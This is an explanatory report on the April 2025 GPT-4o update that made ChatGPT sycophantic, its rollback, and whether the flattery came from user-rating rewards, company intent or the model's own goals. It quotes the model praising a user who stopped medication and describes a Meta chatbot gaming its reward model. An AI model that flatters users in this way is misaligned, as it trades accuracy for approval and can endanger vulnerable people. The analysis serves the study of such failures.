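# The 2025 GPT-4o Sycophancy Rollback: Developer Intent, Training Selection and the Model's Goals

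## The April 2025 update and its withdrawal

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in its chatbot, ChatGPT. Over the following weekend, users posted screenshots in which the chatbot praised them for nearly anything they typed, including decisions that could hurt them. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on Monday 28 April, three days after the release was complete, and restored an older version of GPT-4o. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a short explanation published on 29 April.

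Sycophancy is a chatbot's tendency to flatter users or agree with them at the expense of accuracy or sound advice. A model that abandons a correct answer because the user sounds doubtful is sycophantic, and so is one that endorses a bad plan. OpenAI wrote in its longer postmortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2 May 2025), that the April update had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

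OpenAI's Model Spec, its published statement of how its models should behave, already ruled out sycophancy. It said the assistant was there to help the user, "not flatter them or agree with them all the time", and should act as a firm sounding board when a user asked for criticism. The updated model broke this rule. *Sam Altman says OpenAI will fix ChatGPT's 'annoying' new personality* (Nolan, 2025) compared the passage with the model's replies.

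### How OpenAI trains and updates a chat model

A chat model starts as a large neural network that engineers train to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing. This stage, called pre-training, produces a base model that can continue almost any text but has no settled way of answering questions. Engineers then shape how it answers in two further stages, together called post-training. In supervised fine-tuning, they train the base model on examples of ideal responses, written by people or existing models, so that it learns to reply as an assistant would. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several responses to a prompt, and the engineers score them and adjust the model's weights (the numbers inside the network that determine its output) to make high-scoring kinds of response more likely and low-scoring kinds less likely.

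OpenAI trains with many scores at once, called reward signals, and chooses how much each one counts. Its postmortem mentions correctness, helpfulness, fit with the Model Spec, safety and whether users like the answer. If polite answers score slightly higher on average than curt ones, training makes polite answers more common, even if nobody has written an instruction to be polite. The same holds for any other trait that happens to go with high scores.

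Some of the scores come from users, who can click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button beside ChatGPT's answers. The April update added a reward signal based on these clicks, and OpenAI later named this signal as one likely contributor to the flattery.

OpenAI counted five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the year after the model's launch in May 2024. Each involved new post-training, for which OpenAI's teams often test many small adjustments separately and then combine them into one model. For the April update, engineers built many candidate versions, each with a slightly different recipe, and narrowed them to a handful using tests of intelligence and safety, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation that drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees.

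The remaining candidates went to an A/B test, which gives some users a new version and compares their reactions with those of other users. OpenAI looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which of two answers people prefer side by side, and how much people use the product. The version that did best in April was internally named HH, and the version in service since late March was GG. OpenAI released HH even though some of its expert testers had found its behaviour slightly off.

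### From rollout to rollback

OpenAI started the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it on Friday 25 April. Chief executive Sam Altman announced on X that the update had "improved both intelligence and personality". The entry for that day in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* described better timing in saving memories of past conversations, stronger problem-solving in science and mathematics, and "subtle changes to the way it responds" that would make the model more proactive. It contained nothing about a warmer or more complimentary tone. A week later, OpenAI conceded that it had expected the update to be fairly subtle and that the notes had given too little information.

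Users noticed GPT-4o's flattery almost at once, and Altman, the head of OpenAI, publicly acknowledged it within about a day of the full release. When a user told him that the model felt like a yes-man, he replied, "yeah it glazes too much" (internet slang for praising someone to excess), and promised a fix. Know Your Meme's *GPT-4o Glazing Users* (2025), a day-by-day record of the posts and jokes, includes the exchange. The Saturday 26 April report in The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025) also includes Altman's admission.

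The complaints grew through the weekend. On Saturday a Reddit user posted a screenshot of the chatbot's gushing praise, and the post drew more than 26,000 upvotes in two days. On Sunday another user pointed out the flattery to the chatbot, and it congratulated him on "operating at a higher level of self-awareness than most".

Many of the exchanges that circulated were comic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported that when one user jokingly proposed opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". Another user invented a version of the trolley problem, the philosophers' puzzle about steering a runaway trolley to save some lives at the cost of others, and claimed to have sacrificed three cows and two cats to save a toaster. CNN (2025) quoted ChatGPT's answer that the choice was not wrong, "it's just revealing". Other exchanges were serious. When a user wrote of having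 stopped taking medication and begun a spiritual awakening, ChatGPT replied, "I am so proud of you".

Such screenshots are weak evidence of how often GPT-4o gave these replies. People share the most absurd or alarming ones, several of the prompts were plainly tests or jokes, and a single image does not show the earlier conversation or the user's standing instructions. OpenAI declined to comment to the BBC on the medication exchange, Gerken reports in *Update that made ChatGPT 'dangerously' sycophantic pulled*. However, OpenAI confirmed the general pattern from its own monitoring. The pattern also began before 25 April. Know Your Meme notes that complaints about an over-agreeable GPT-4o were circulating before the update.

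Late in the evening of Sunday 27 April, Altman wrote that "the last couple of GPT-4o updates" had made the model's personality "too sycophant-y and annoying", and added that some parts of them were very good. His wording covers the March version as well as the April one. The same night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions that a company places ahead of every conversation and that users do not normally see. A new system prompt takes effect without retraining, so it was the quickest fix available.

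OpenAI did not publish its system prompts, but a user had extracted the versions from before and after the change. The programmer Simon Willison compared them in *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (2025). The old prompt instructed the model to adapt to the user's tone and "try to match the user's vibe". The new one instructed it to be direct and to "avoid ungrounded or sycophantic flattery".

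At first, the old system prompt appeared to be the cause. On Monday Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, wrote that the company had launched with a system message that had "unintended behavior effects" and had since found an antidote (post reproduced in VentureBeat, 2025). Willison also first presented the old prompt as the cause, but later added a correction saying OpenAI had confirmed that the line about the user's vibe had not caused the problem. The new prompt was a temporary workaround while the company restored the older model. Other observers had reported that the line was in the prompt long before April, so it could not on its own explain a change that arrived on April 25.

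According to The Decoder, former Microsoft executive Mikhail Parakhin said that once fine-tuning has made a model sycophantic, the tendency is in the weights and a prompt cannot simply switch it off. OpenAI's response is consistent with this. It began a full rollback on Monday 28 April and took about 24 hours over it to keep the service stable. On Tuesday Altman said that the rollback was complete for free users and that paying users would follow. By late that day every user was back on an older GPT-4o, according to Engadget's *OpenAI rolls back update that made ChatGPT an ass-kissing weirdo* (2025).

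OpenAI published a brief first explanation the same Tuesday. The company wrote that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", and that GPT-4o had drifted as a result towards answers that were "overly supportive but disingenuous". Willison (2025), in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, found the post thin and thought it more notable that OpenAI had published one at all. A fuller postmortem followed on Friday 2 May, with the dates, an outline of the training process and a first account of what had gone wrong. In it, OpenAI also promised to add tests for sycophancy to its pre-release checks, treat personality faults as grounds for blocking a launch, and announce even small updates.

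The rollback restored an earlier GPT-4o, the March version GG, but did not end complaints of flattery. Wilkins was still reporting them two weeks later in *AI Brown-Nosing Is Becoming a Huge Problem for Society*. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in August 2025, brought it back when users protested, and retired it from the product in February 2026, according to Engadget's *OpenAI has officially retired the controversial GPT-4o model*.

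### Three explanations of the flattery

The question of why the update flattered people can be about the company, the training process or the model, and the answers are easy to confuse. OpenAI confuses them in one sentence of its postmortem, writing that the updated model "aimed to please the user" and had effects that "were not intended". Read literally, this means the model had an aim that the company did not share.

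An analogy helps to separate the answers. Suppose a bakery mixes its biscuit dough by hand, so the amount of sugar varies a little from batch to batch, and each week it repeats the recipe of the batch that sold best. Customers buy slightly more of the sweeter batches, so after a year the biscuits are far sweeter. They became sweeter because the sweeter batches sold better, even though no baker intended the change and biscuits have no goals.

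- Developer intent is what the people who built and released the model were trying to bring about. The bakery would have had such an intent if the owner had decided that the biscuit ought to be sweeter and added sugar. In the case of GPT-4o, the claim is that OpenAI meant its chatbot to flatter people, perhaps because flattered people come back.
- Selected function is the effect of a behaviour that explains why a selection process kept or strengthened it, whether or not anyone intended that. Sweetness had the effect of raising sales, and the raised sales are why the recipe survived. The matching claim about GPT-4o is that agreeable answers earned better scores from users, and that training made such answers more common for that reason.
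- A system goal is an outcome that the model itself represents and adjusts its behaviour to reach. A biscuit cannot have one. It is less obvious that a language model cannot, so the claim that GPT-4o wanted to please its users is at least open to investigation.

Memos, launch decisions and staff recollections are evidence about developer intent. To identify the selected function, an investigator would check which answers the reward signals favoured. A system goal is the hardest to establish, since the investigator would need to examine the model's internals, or change the circumstances so that flattery no longer pleased the user and see whether the model found another way to please.

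More than one of the three can be true at once, and the answer can change over time. A baker who notices that the sweet batches are winning and carries on has begun to accept sweetness, even if he never chose it. The biscuit example is simpler than the case of GPT-4o because the bakery selects once, among whole batches, whereas OpenAI selected at two levels. Reinforcement learning favoured some answers over others during training, and the A/B test then favoured one finished version over its rivals.

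In its release note for an August 2024 update to GPT-4o, OpenAI reported that ChatGPT users tended to prefer the new version. It added that it would have liked to tell them exactly how the responses differed, but that measuring and describing such changes still required research. A company in this position can choose a style of response because users like it, without yet being able to describe that style.

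## User ratings as the cause

If training selected the flattery, the first cause to consider is the user-ratings signal, a score that OpenAI built from thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks and added in the April update. On this explanation, users gave agreeable answers a thumbs-up somewhat more often, so training made such answers more common. OpenAI gave two versions of this explanation within a week but published no measurements with either, so most of the evidence that training can work this way comes from other researchers.

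### OpenAI's two accounts

In its explanation of 29 April, OpenAI wrote that it starts from the principles in its Model Spec and routinely uses thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks to teach its models how to apply them. The only cause it gave for the flattery, which it stated without hedging, was that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and too little on how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. To correct this, it promised to change how it collects and uses feedback so as to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction".

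By 2 May OpenAI had a more complicated explanation and was less sure of it, qualifying all four causal claims in its postmortem. The update had combined several candidate improvements that had each looked beneficial alone, including changes to how OpenAI used user feedback, memory and fresher data.

| OpenAI's claim | How OpenAI qualified it |
|---|---|
| Each change contributed to sycophancy once engineers had combined them all | "early assessment"; "may have played a part" |
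| Together, the changes weakened the influence of the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check | "we believe" |
| User feedback favours more agreeable answers, and this amplified the shift | "can sometimes"; "likely" |
| ChatGPT's memory of past conversations makes sycophancy worse | "in some cases"; no evidence of a broad effect |

In OpenAI's account, the user-ratings signal was one of the changes that together diluted the primary reward signal, and it also pushed directly towards agreement. OpenAI cited it as an example and did not call it the main cause. It also said the signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

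In its postmortem, OpenAI did not define the primary reward signal, publish the weight of any signal, or describe retraining the model without the new signal. It also did not explain how fresher data or memory could weaken a reward signal. The phrase "holding sycophancy in check" implies that something was pushing GPT-4o towards sycophancy before the update, but OpenAI did not identify it.

The accounts of 29 April and 2 May are compatible, because a thumbs rating records a reaction to a single answer, which is about as short-term as feedback can be. But they suggest different repairs. If the problem was the short time horizon, OpenAI should collect feedback over weeks instead of seconds. If the problem was dilution of the primary reward signal, OpenAI should give that signal more weight, and slower feedback from the same users might not help. The later account probably deserves more trust,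 since OpenAI wrote it after several more days of investigation and was specific about the mechanism. That account is hedged, though, and later retellings in which the thumbs data simply caused the flattery are closer to the 29 April version.

### How training reweights a model's answers

OpenAI did not explain how a signal that only sometimes favours agreement could change a model so noticeably. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out a mechanism in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), engineers usually train a separate network, the reward model, to predict which answers people prefer, and then use its scores to train the chat model.

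The analysis starts from a standard description of what such training tries to achieve: the highest possible reward without moving too far from the starting model. A number called beta (β) sets the balance between the two. With a small β the trained model stays close to where it began, and with a large β it moves much further towards high-scoring answers. This problem has an exact solution. Take one prompt. Let p(y) be the probability that the starting model gives answer y, and let r(y) be the reward for that answer. The ideal trained model then gives the answer with probability

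p′(y) = p(y) × exp(β × r(y)) ÷ Z

where exp is the exponential function and Z is the number that makes all the probabilities add up to 1. Training of this kind adds no new answers. It takes each answer that the starting model could already give and multiplies its probability by a weight, exp(β × r), that grows quickly as the score rises.

Now suppose that some of the possible answers flatter the user. Shapira and colleagues prove that training raises the share of flattering answers exactly when flattery has a positive covariance with the weight. In plain terms, flattering answers must carry larger weights on average than the other answers do. The size of the change is

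change in share = s × (1 − s) × (F − P) ÷ Z

where s is the share of flattering answers in the starting model, F is the average weight of a flattering answer and P is the average weight of a plain one. If F is larger than P, flattery becomes more common, and if it is smaller, flattery becomes rarer. The factor s × (1 − s) is zero when the starting model never flatters, so this process can amplify flattery but cannot create it. A model that is firm in its knowledge and almost never gives way to the user has little for the reward to amplify.

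The paper concerns a narrow kind of sycophancy, agreement with a false belief that the user has stated or implied. But the proof holds for any trait that an answer either has or lacks, so it also covers praise and emotional validation, which were much of what users complained about in April.

Averages of exponentials are hard to reason about, so Shapira and colleagues also derive a simpler test for small β. The weight is then roughly 1 + β × r, so comparing average weights reduces to comparing average rewards. Under this test, called the mean-gap condition, training increases flattery if flattering answers score higher on average than plain ones.

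The mean-gap condition can fail when β is large, because the exponential gives very high scores a huge weight. In an invented case, every plain answer scores 1, while nine in ten flattering answers score 0 and one in ten scores 3, so flattering answers average 0.3. At a β of 0.1, the average weights are about 1.04 for flattery and 1.11 for plain answers, so flattery becomes rarer, as the mean-gap condition predicts. At a β of 2, they are about 41 and 7.4, so the few flattering answers that score 3 make flattery much more common despite its lower average score.

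Shapira and colleagues' theory assumes that the reward model has learned from unlimited data and that training reaches the exact optimum, and they note that neither is true of real systems. OpenAI's description of reinforcement learning is broadly similar to the theory's, but the company named no algorithm, and nobody outside it can say how large the effective β was.

### A worked example with invented numbers

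Suppose the starting model flatters the user in 20% of its answers and answers plainly in the other 80%, and β is 2. The primary reward signal gives a plain answer a score of 1 and a flattering answer a score of 0. The user-ratings signal does the reverse. The total score is a weighted average of the two signals, and an engineer chooses the weight on user ratings.

If the engineer puts a weight of 0.7 on user ratings and 0.3 on the primary signal, a plain answer scores 0.3 and a flattering answer scores 0.7. Multiplying by β and taking exponentials gives factors of exp(0.6), or 1.82, for plain answers and exp(1.4), or 4.06, for flattering ones. The plain answers' 80% becomes 0.8 × 1.82 = 1.46, and the flattering answers' 20% becomes 0.2 × 4.06 = 0.81. The sum, 2.27, is Z, so the flattering answers' new share is 0.81 / 2.27, or about 36%. The same steps give the other rows below.

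| Weight on user ratings | Score of a plain answer | Score of a flattering answer | Flattering answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 3% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 10% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 20% |
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 36% |

At a weight of 0.3, plain answers still score higher than flattering ones and training still halves flattery, to 10%, as the mean-gap condition predicts. But ChatGPT's users never use the starting model, so they compare a new release with the previous one. If engineers had trained the previous release on the primary signal alone, users would see flattery rise from 3% to 10%. An update can therefore cause an obvious jump in flattery even though its total reward favours plain answers.

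Flattery can increase even if user ratings do not favour it. If the user-ratings signal is replaced with one that gives every answer a score of 0.5, giving that signal a weight of 0.7 raises flattery from 3% to 12%, because the primary signal then counts for less. However much weight it gets, this indifferent signal cannot push flattery above the starting model's 20%. Going higher requires ratings that favour flattery. These two effects correspond, respectively, to OpenAI's claims that the combined changes weakened the primary reward signal and that user feedback then amplified the shift.

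Engineers could also keep the primary signal at full strength and add the user-ratings signal to it. In the example, adding user ratings at a weight of 0.5 gives plain answers a score of 1 and flattering answers a score of 0.5, and flattery rises from 3% to about 8%. The primary signal can therefore lose influence without anyone reducing its weight. This approach fits OpenAI's description of an additional signal better than a swap does.

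Shapira and colleagues calculate the smallest penalty that engineers would have to subtract from the score of every flattering answer to stop training from raising flattery above its starting level. In the example with a weight of 0.7, the penalty is 0.4, the gap between the two scores, and it brings flattery back to 20%. Any reward signal that scores flattery low has the same effect as long as it has enough influence on training, and one reasonable reading is that OpenAI's primary reward signal had been doing this. The penalty requires a reliable way to detect sycophancy during training, and Shapira and colleagues have not tried it on a real model.

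### From people's choices to a reward

The worked example simply assumes that user ratings favour flattery. In the second half of their paper, Shapira and colleagues ask when a reward model would learn such a bias from people. They consider the usual kind of data, in which a rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Consider a prompt in which the user holds a mistaken belief. The only comparisons that bear on the bias are those between an answer that goes along with the mistake and an answer that corrects it. If the reward model can reproduce the raters' choices exactly, then agreeing answers score higher on average when the average log-odds of an agreeing answer winning such a comparison is positive. (Odds of 3 to 1 mean that it wins three times out of four, and the log-odds is the logarithm of that ratio. It is zero when the two answers are equally likely to win.)

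This condition is stricter than a majority of raters preferring agreement. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the agreeing answer wins 60% of the time in nine out of ten pairs, but only 1% of the time in the tenth, where the answer is absurd. It wins about 54% of all comparisons, but its average log-odds is slightly below zero, so the reward model scores correction higher on average. A few strong rejections of sycophantic answers can outweigh many mild preferences for them.

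To see how often real reward models have the bias, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions from standard benchmarks and added pressure from the user. In some prompts the user suggested a wrong answer, with a phrase such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". In others the user challenged the model's first answer and asked whether it was sure. For each prompt they generated 128 answers, instructing the model to endorse the user's mistake in half of them and correct it in the other half. They scored all the answers with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30 to 40% of the prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score. The figure was slightly higher when the user challenged the model directly, and similar across the benchmarks and reward models they tried.

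They also tested whether this gap predicts what happens when engineers select for high scores. They drew several answers per prompt from a standard chat model and kept the one with the highest reward. As they drew more answers, the kept answer was sycophantic more often on prompts where the reward favoured agreement, and less often on prompts where it favoured correction. The model was also more sycophantic after full reinforcement learning than before it.

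This supports the mechanism but does not measure OpenAI's system. The reward favoured the correct answer on 60 to 70% of the prompts, so these reward models mostly pushed towards accuracy. The scored answers were produced under instructions to agree or to correct, so they separate the two behaviours more clearly than a chat model's answers do without such instructions. The public reward models also differ from OpenAI's, and thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks differ from side-by-side comparisons. The reweighting formula holds for any reward, but the conditions on raters' choices assume comparisons between two answers.

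Shapira and colleagues suggest two reasons why raters would favour agreement with a mistake. A rater may prefer an answer that seems kind or saves the user's face, even without sharing the user's belief. Or the rater may hold the same mistaken belief and think the agreeing answer is correct. The second reason should matter most when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the answer, because that person holds the belief. They therefore conjecture that training on such ratings produces more sycophantic rewards and models than training on independent raters' judgements.

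A thumbs click in ChatGPT fits the description. The user who asked whether a plan was good also rates the answer, and no one else checks it. If the conjecture is right, the user-ratings signal came from the raters least suited to this purpose. Shapira and colleagues argue for the conjecture but offer no experiment to support it.

### What Meta found in its thumbs-up data

Meta met a similar problem with the chatbots that people talk to as fictional or custom characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta built 15 versions between January 2024 and April 2025 and openly aimed to increase engagement, meaning how many people used the characters and how much.

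The reward had a similar structure to the one in OpenAI's postmortem. Its main component came from trained annotators' preferences, and auxiliary components came from models that predicted user behaviour, such as whether a user would continue the conversation within ten minutes or react with a thumbs-up. Nie and colleagues say they relied mainly on annotators because user behaviour stays noisy even after heavy filtering, whereas the team can control what annotators see and how they judge it.

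In a small study, the model that predicted thumbs-up reactions mostly tracked the annotators' preferences, which matches OpenAI's remark that the clicks are often useful. But the researchers concluded that such models were unsuitable for direct use as a reward in reinforcement learning, because a chat model could raise its predicted thumbs-up score without giving better answers.

- **Delayed feedback.** Users often skipped the thumbs-up on an early clarifying question and reacted only to the concrete answer at the end. The thumbs-up model therefore scored long answers above useful questions.
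- **Ending bias.** Users tended to click thumbs-up as a conversation closed, when thanks and good wishes are common. The thumbs-up model therefore rewarded flattery, and Nie and colleagues linked this to ChatGPT's sycophancy problem.
- **Uneven ratios.** The balance of positive and negative reactions differed greatly between kinds of conversation, such as romantic role-play and requests for images. The thumbs-up model could score a response by recognising the kind of conversation instead of judging its quality.
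- **Confounding context.** The model gave too much weight to how satisfied the user had seemed in earlier turns, and too little to the latest response.

The team decided to use these models only as extra scores when ranking candidate answers for a set of training examples. The failed release of the twelfth version reinforced this decision. The reward model scored the new answers above the old ones 70.7% of the time on users' conversations but only 43.7% of the time on internal ones, and a measure of how much people used the chatbots fell by 2.9%. The version had learned to raise its score in ways that real users did not value. Afterwards the team treated a reward-model win rate above 65% as a warning sign.

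This evidence is useful because Meta wanted engagement and so had a commercial reason to use thumbs-up data as directly as possible, but its engineers held back because the data trained the wrong things. It is limited evidence about GPT-4o, however. Nie and colleagues give no figures for the ending bias, and the flattery in it consists of polite goodbyes, which are much milder than congratulating someone who has stopped taking medication. Their link to ChatGPT relies on OpenAI's postmortem, so it does not independently confirm what happened there.

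Not every unwanted habit in Meta's models came from the reward. In one experiment, the team removed all emojis from what the reward model saw, so that it could not reward them. The chat model's average emoji use still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 per response over 120 training steps, because it copied the style of the earlier conversation.

### Whether people rate agreement more highly

The case still needs evidence that ordinary users rate answers higher when the answers agree with them. Sharma and colleagues reported similar evidence in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023). After controlling for truthfulness and other qualities, they found that people were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's beliefs. Newer experiments have tested this in live conversations between people and more recent models.

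The largest set comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, Science, 2026), which reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined themselves in a dispute in which the consensus of an online forum was that they were in the wrong, then read a reply that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. In the other, 800 people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it over eight turns with a chatbot that either endorsed or disapproved of their actions.

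Participants rated the endorsing replies about 9 to 15% higher in quality. They also trusted the chatbot more and were 13% more likely to say that they would return to it. A warm and humanlike style made no significant difference to the quality ratings, so people seem to have rewarded the endorsement more than the tone. They generally did not recognise the endorsement as flattery and often called the chatbot "objective", "fair" or "honest", so users like them would have no reason to click thumbs-down on such replies.

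OpenAI's first proposed remedy was to weigh long-term satisfaction more heavily. But if flattered people intend to come back, as Cheng and colleagues' result suggests, measuring whether they return could also reward flattery. However, Cheng and colleagues asked about intentions straight after one conversation, while OpenAI was worried about how people's use of ChatGPT develops over a longer period.

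These experiments are also loosely relevant to the conjecture about people who rate answers to their own prompts. Only the participants who discussed a real conflict of their own were in that position. Their preference for endorsement was about 0.5 points on a seven-point scale, smaller than the 0.6 and 0.9 points among participants who imagined a dispute. This is the opposite of what would be expected if the conjecture were true, but the two designs differ in too many other ways for the comparison to be strong evidence. For example, participants who imagined a dispute read a single prepared reply, while the others held a whole conversation.

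Cheng and colleagues compared endorsement only with disapproval, without a neutral chatbot, and found that people often took neutral replies as quiet approval. This makes it hard to tell from their data whether people like flattery or merely dislike criticism. The difference matters for GPT-4o because the model was already agreeable before April, so the question is whether users would rate an even more agreeable version higher.

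In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) instructed GPT-5.4-mini to put accuracy first, to be mildly sycophantic, or to be strongly sycophantic, and compared these versions with one given no special instructions. One group of 200 people discussed policy questions with the model, and another group of 198 received feedback on emails they had written. People rated the accuracy-first version as less respectful and less satisfying than the other three. They did not rate either sycophantic version significantly higher than the version without special instructions.

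The uninstructed version was itself fairly sycophantic. When a simulated user kept pressing it to change its answers to factual questions, its accuracy was 59.6%, compared with 81.9% for the accuracy-first version and 8.7% for the strongly sycophantic one. On these results, a chatbot would get lower ratings for standing firm, but an ordinary chatbot would gain little by becoming strongly sycophantic. However, each study had about 50 people per version, so it could have missed a modest preference for the strongly sycophantic one.

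*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports an experiment that found a stronger preference for flattery. In it, 500 people talked briefly with a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, then chose the one they would most like to keep talking to. The sycophantic chatbot was chosen by 54.6%, compared with the third expected by chance. The people who chose it tended to say that it had understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it had given the most useful advice. A thumbs-up click does not distinguish feeling understood from getting useful advice, so a reward built from clicks would treat feeling understood as though it were good advice.

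People do not reward every kind of flattery. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), which developed a questionnaire for measuring sycophancy, found that participants tended to trust a chatbot less if it seemed more obsequious (a correlation of −0.26) and more if it seemed more excited (0.24). Uncritical agreement had almost no relation to trust. Many of the April screenshots show praise that most readers would call obsequious. The study suggests that people who noticed it would have rated it lower, which may be why the public backlash was so quick. This is consistent with the worked example, because a reward can favour agreeable answers overall even if many users dislike the worst of them.

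The strongest objection to blaming human ratings comes from a Meta study of large collections of them, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026). The study used an automated grader to judge whether the user's claim in each conversation was sound and how agreeable each answer was. It then calculated how much more often people preferred the more agreeable answer than the less agreeable one. A gap of zero means that raters showed no preference for agreement.

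| Dataset | Who chose between answers | Overall gap (points) | Gap on correct factual claims | Gap on invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | Members of the public, on an open website | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic; no relation to OpenAI's HH) | Paid workers playing the part of a user | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries, in a study of differing values | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

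The overall lean towards agreement is small, and in every dataset the most common outcome was two equally agreeable answers. Much of the lean also comes from cases where agreement was right, such as when a user had stated a fact correctly. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that the data weaken the simple explanation that people teach models to flatter because they generally prefer flattery.

The last column complicates that conclusion for ChatGPT. Members of the public on Chatbot Arena favoured the more agreeable answer by a wide margin when the user's moral or interpersonal claim was invalid, and the gap in that dataset was also larger when the stakes were high (16.3 points, against 7.8 when low). Of the three groups, they most resemble ChatGPT users rating answers with a thumbs up or down, and they leaned furthest towards agreement on the kind of question where it can do the most harm.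 The comparison cannot isolate the cause, because the three datasets differ in their questions, instructions and raters.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a model could learn to be sycophantic even from raters who reward agreement only when it is deserved. If most users are right most of the time, the model may learn the broader lesson that agreeing with the user earns a high score. The researchers examined only the ratings and did not train a model on them, so they did not test whether this happens.

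## Company purpose as the cause

The flattery may reflect what OpenAI was trying to bring about, because its staff chose which signals to train on, which candidates to test and which version to release. User ratings could also have made flattery more common without anybody at the company wanting it. Most of the evidence comes from the New York Times investigation of November 2025 and OpenAI's postmortem. The two accounts are consistent on much of what happened before the launch, but they appear to differ on whether anyone had identified the flattery by then.

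### The case that OpenAI meant it

OpenAI wanted people to keep returning to ChatGPT. Nick Turley, who became head of ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that in early 2023 the company hired an audience-measurement firm, which it later bought, to track the chatbot's hourly, daily, weekly and monthly users. He recalled that this was controversial among colleagues who had until then judged their work by how impressive it was. By April 2025, when Turley was overseeing the GPT-4o update, the rate at which people returned daily or weekly had become an important measure of success.

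OpenAI also made the chatbot friendly on purpose. Its Model Behavior team was responsible for ChatGPT's tone and over the years had helped turn the voice of "a prudent robot" into that of "a warm, empathetic friend", in the reporters' words. The system prompt's instruction to match the user's vibe had a similar aim.

In the A/B test, HH did well on the measures the company cared about. Four employees told the reporters that users preferred its responses and were more likely to come back to it daily. The Model Behavior team then ran what OpenAI calls a "vibe check", in which experienced staff talk to a new model and judge how it behaves. A member of the team said HH felt off because it was too eager to keep the conversation going and validated the user in over-the-top language. According to three employees, the team created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI released HH despite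 the team's concerns.

The company had earlier warnings. A researcher described the risk of "sycophant models" in 2021. In March 2025, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received many emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. Altman asked several senior staff to look into the emails, and Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, said the emails "got it on our radar".

In its strongest form, the case doesn't depend on anyone at OpenAI having asked for flattery. The company wanted people to return, found a version that brought them back, and chose it even though its own specialists had said it over-validated them. When OpenAI withdrew HH, it restored a version that Altman had also called too sycophantic.

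The weak step in this argument is inferring that OpenAI wanted to flatter people because it wanted them to return. Hannah Wong, an OpenAI spokesperson, told the reporters that the company pays attention to return visits "because that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". That is reasonable to believe about most tools. HH also came out of an effort to improve science, coding and intuition, and engineers had been working on the chatbot's memory, so people may have returned for several reasons. Hill and Valentino-DeVries do not report how much more often people came back, or which of HH's traits brought them back. The A/B result shows that OpenAI liked a version that flattered people, but not that it liked the version because of the flattery.

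OpenAI had reason to doubt that frequent use is a sign of usefulness. In autumn 2024 its safety researchers and a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and ran a month-long study of 981 people recruited to use it daily. The people who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. This does not prove that heavy use caused these outcomes, since unhappy people may talk to a chatbot more. But the result should have made OpenAI wary of treating a rise in use as good news.

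### Two accounts of the launch decision

OpenAI had already acknowledged most of what the Times later reported in its own postmortem. The A/B results were good but some expert testers were uneasy, so the company had to decide whether to hold back the update "based only on the subjective flags of the expert testers". It launched the update because of the positive signals from users, and later admitted that this was "the wrong call".

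The accounts appear to disagree about what the testers noticed. OpenAI wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in its hands-on testing, because some testers were more concerned about the change in the model's tone and style. In the same sentence, it conceded that its staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while". The Slack channel set up to discuss sycophancy may have been part of that discussion rather than the formal test, so both accounts could be accurate. The testers may also have reported sycophancy as a problem with tone, since a complaint that a model validates users in over-the-top language is also a description of sycophancy.

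The timing is uncertain too. Hill and Valentino-DeVries mention the channel after the vibe check and before the launch, but give no date. The two accounts do not conflict if the team opened the channel after the launch, but if the team opened it earlier, OpenAI's statement is true only in a narrow sense that depends on the word "explicitly". The order in which the article presents events makes the earlier date more likely.

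Some of the current and former employees who spoke to the Times had the company's approval, while others stayed anonymous because they feared for their jobs. The reporters say how many people support most of the important claims, so it is fairly safe to believe that HH raised daily return rates and that the channel existed. However, they do not quote any message from the channel or name the person who made the final decision. Their sources were also speaking months after the events, and after the first lawsuits, when an objection could easily seem clearer than it had been.

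OpenAI wrote its account within a week, with access to its own records, and admitted a mistake that it could have left vague. But it chose what to disclose and had its reputation to protect. It did not publish the testers' comments or the A/B results, so outsiders cannot check its description of them.

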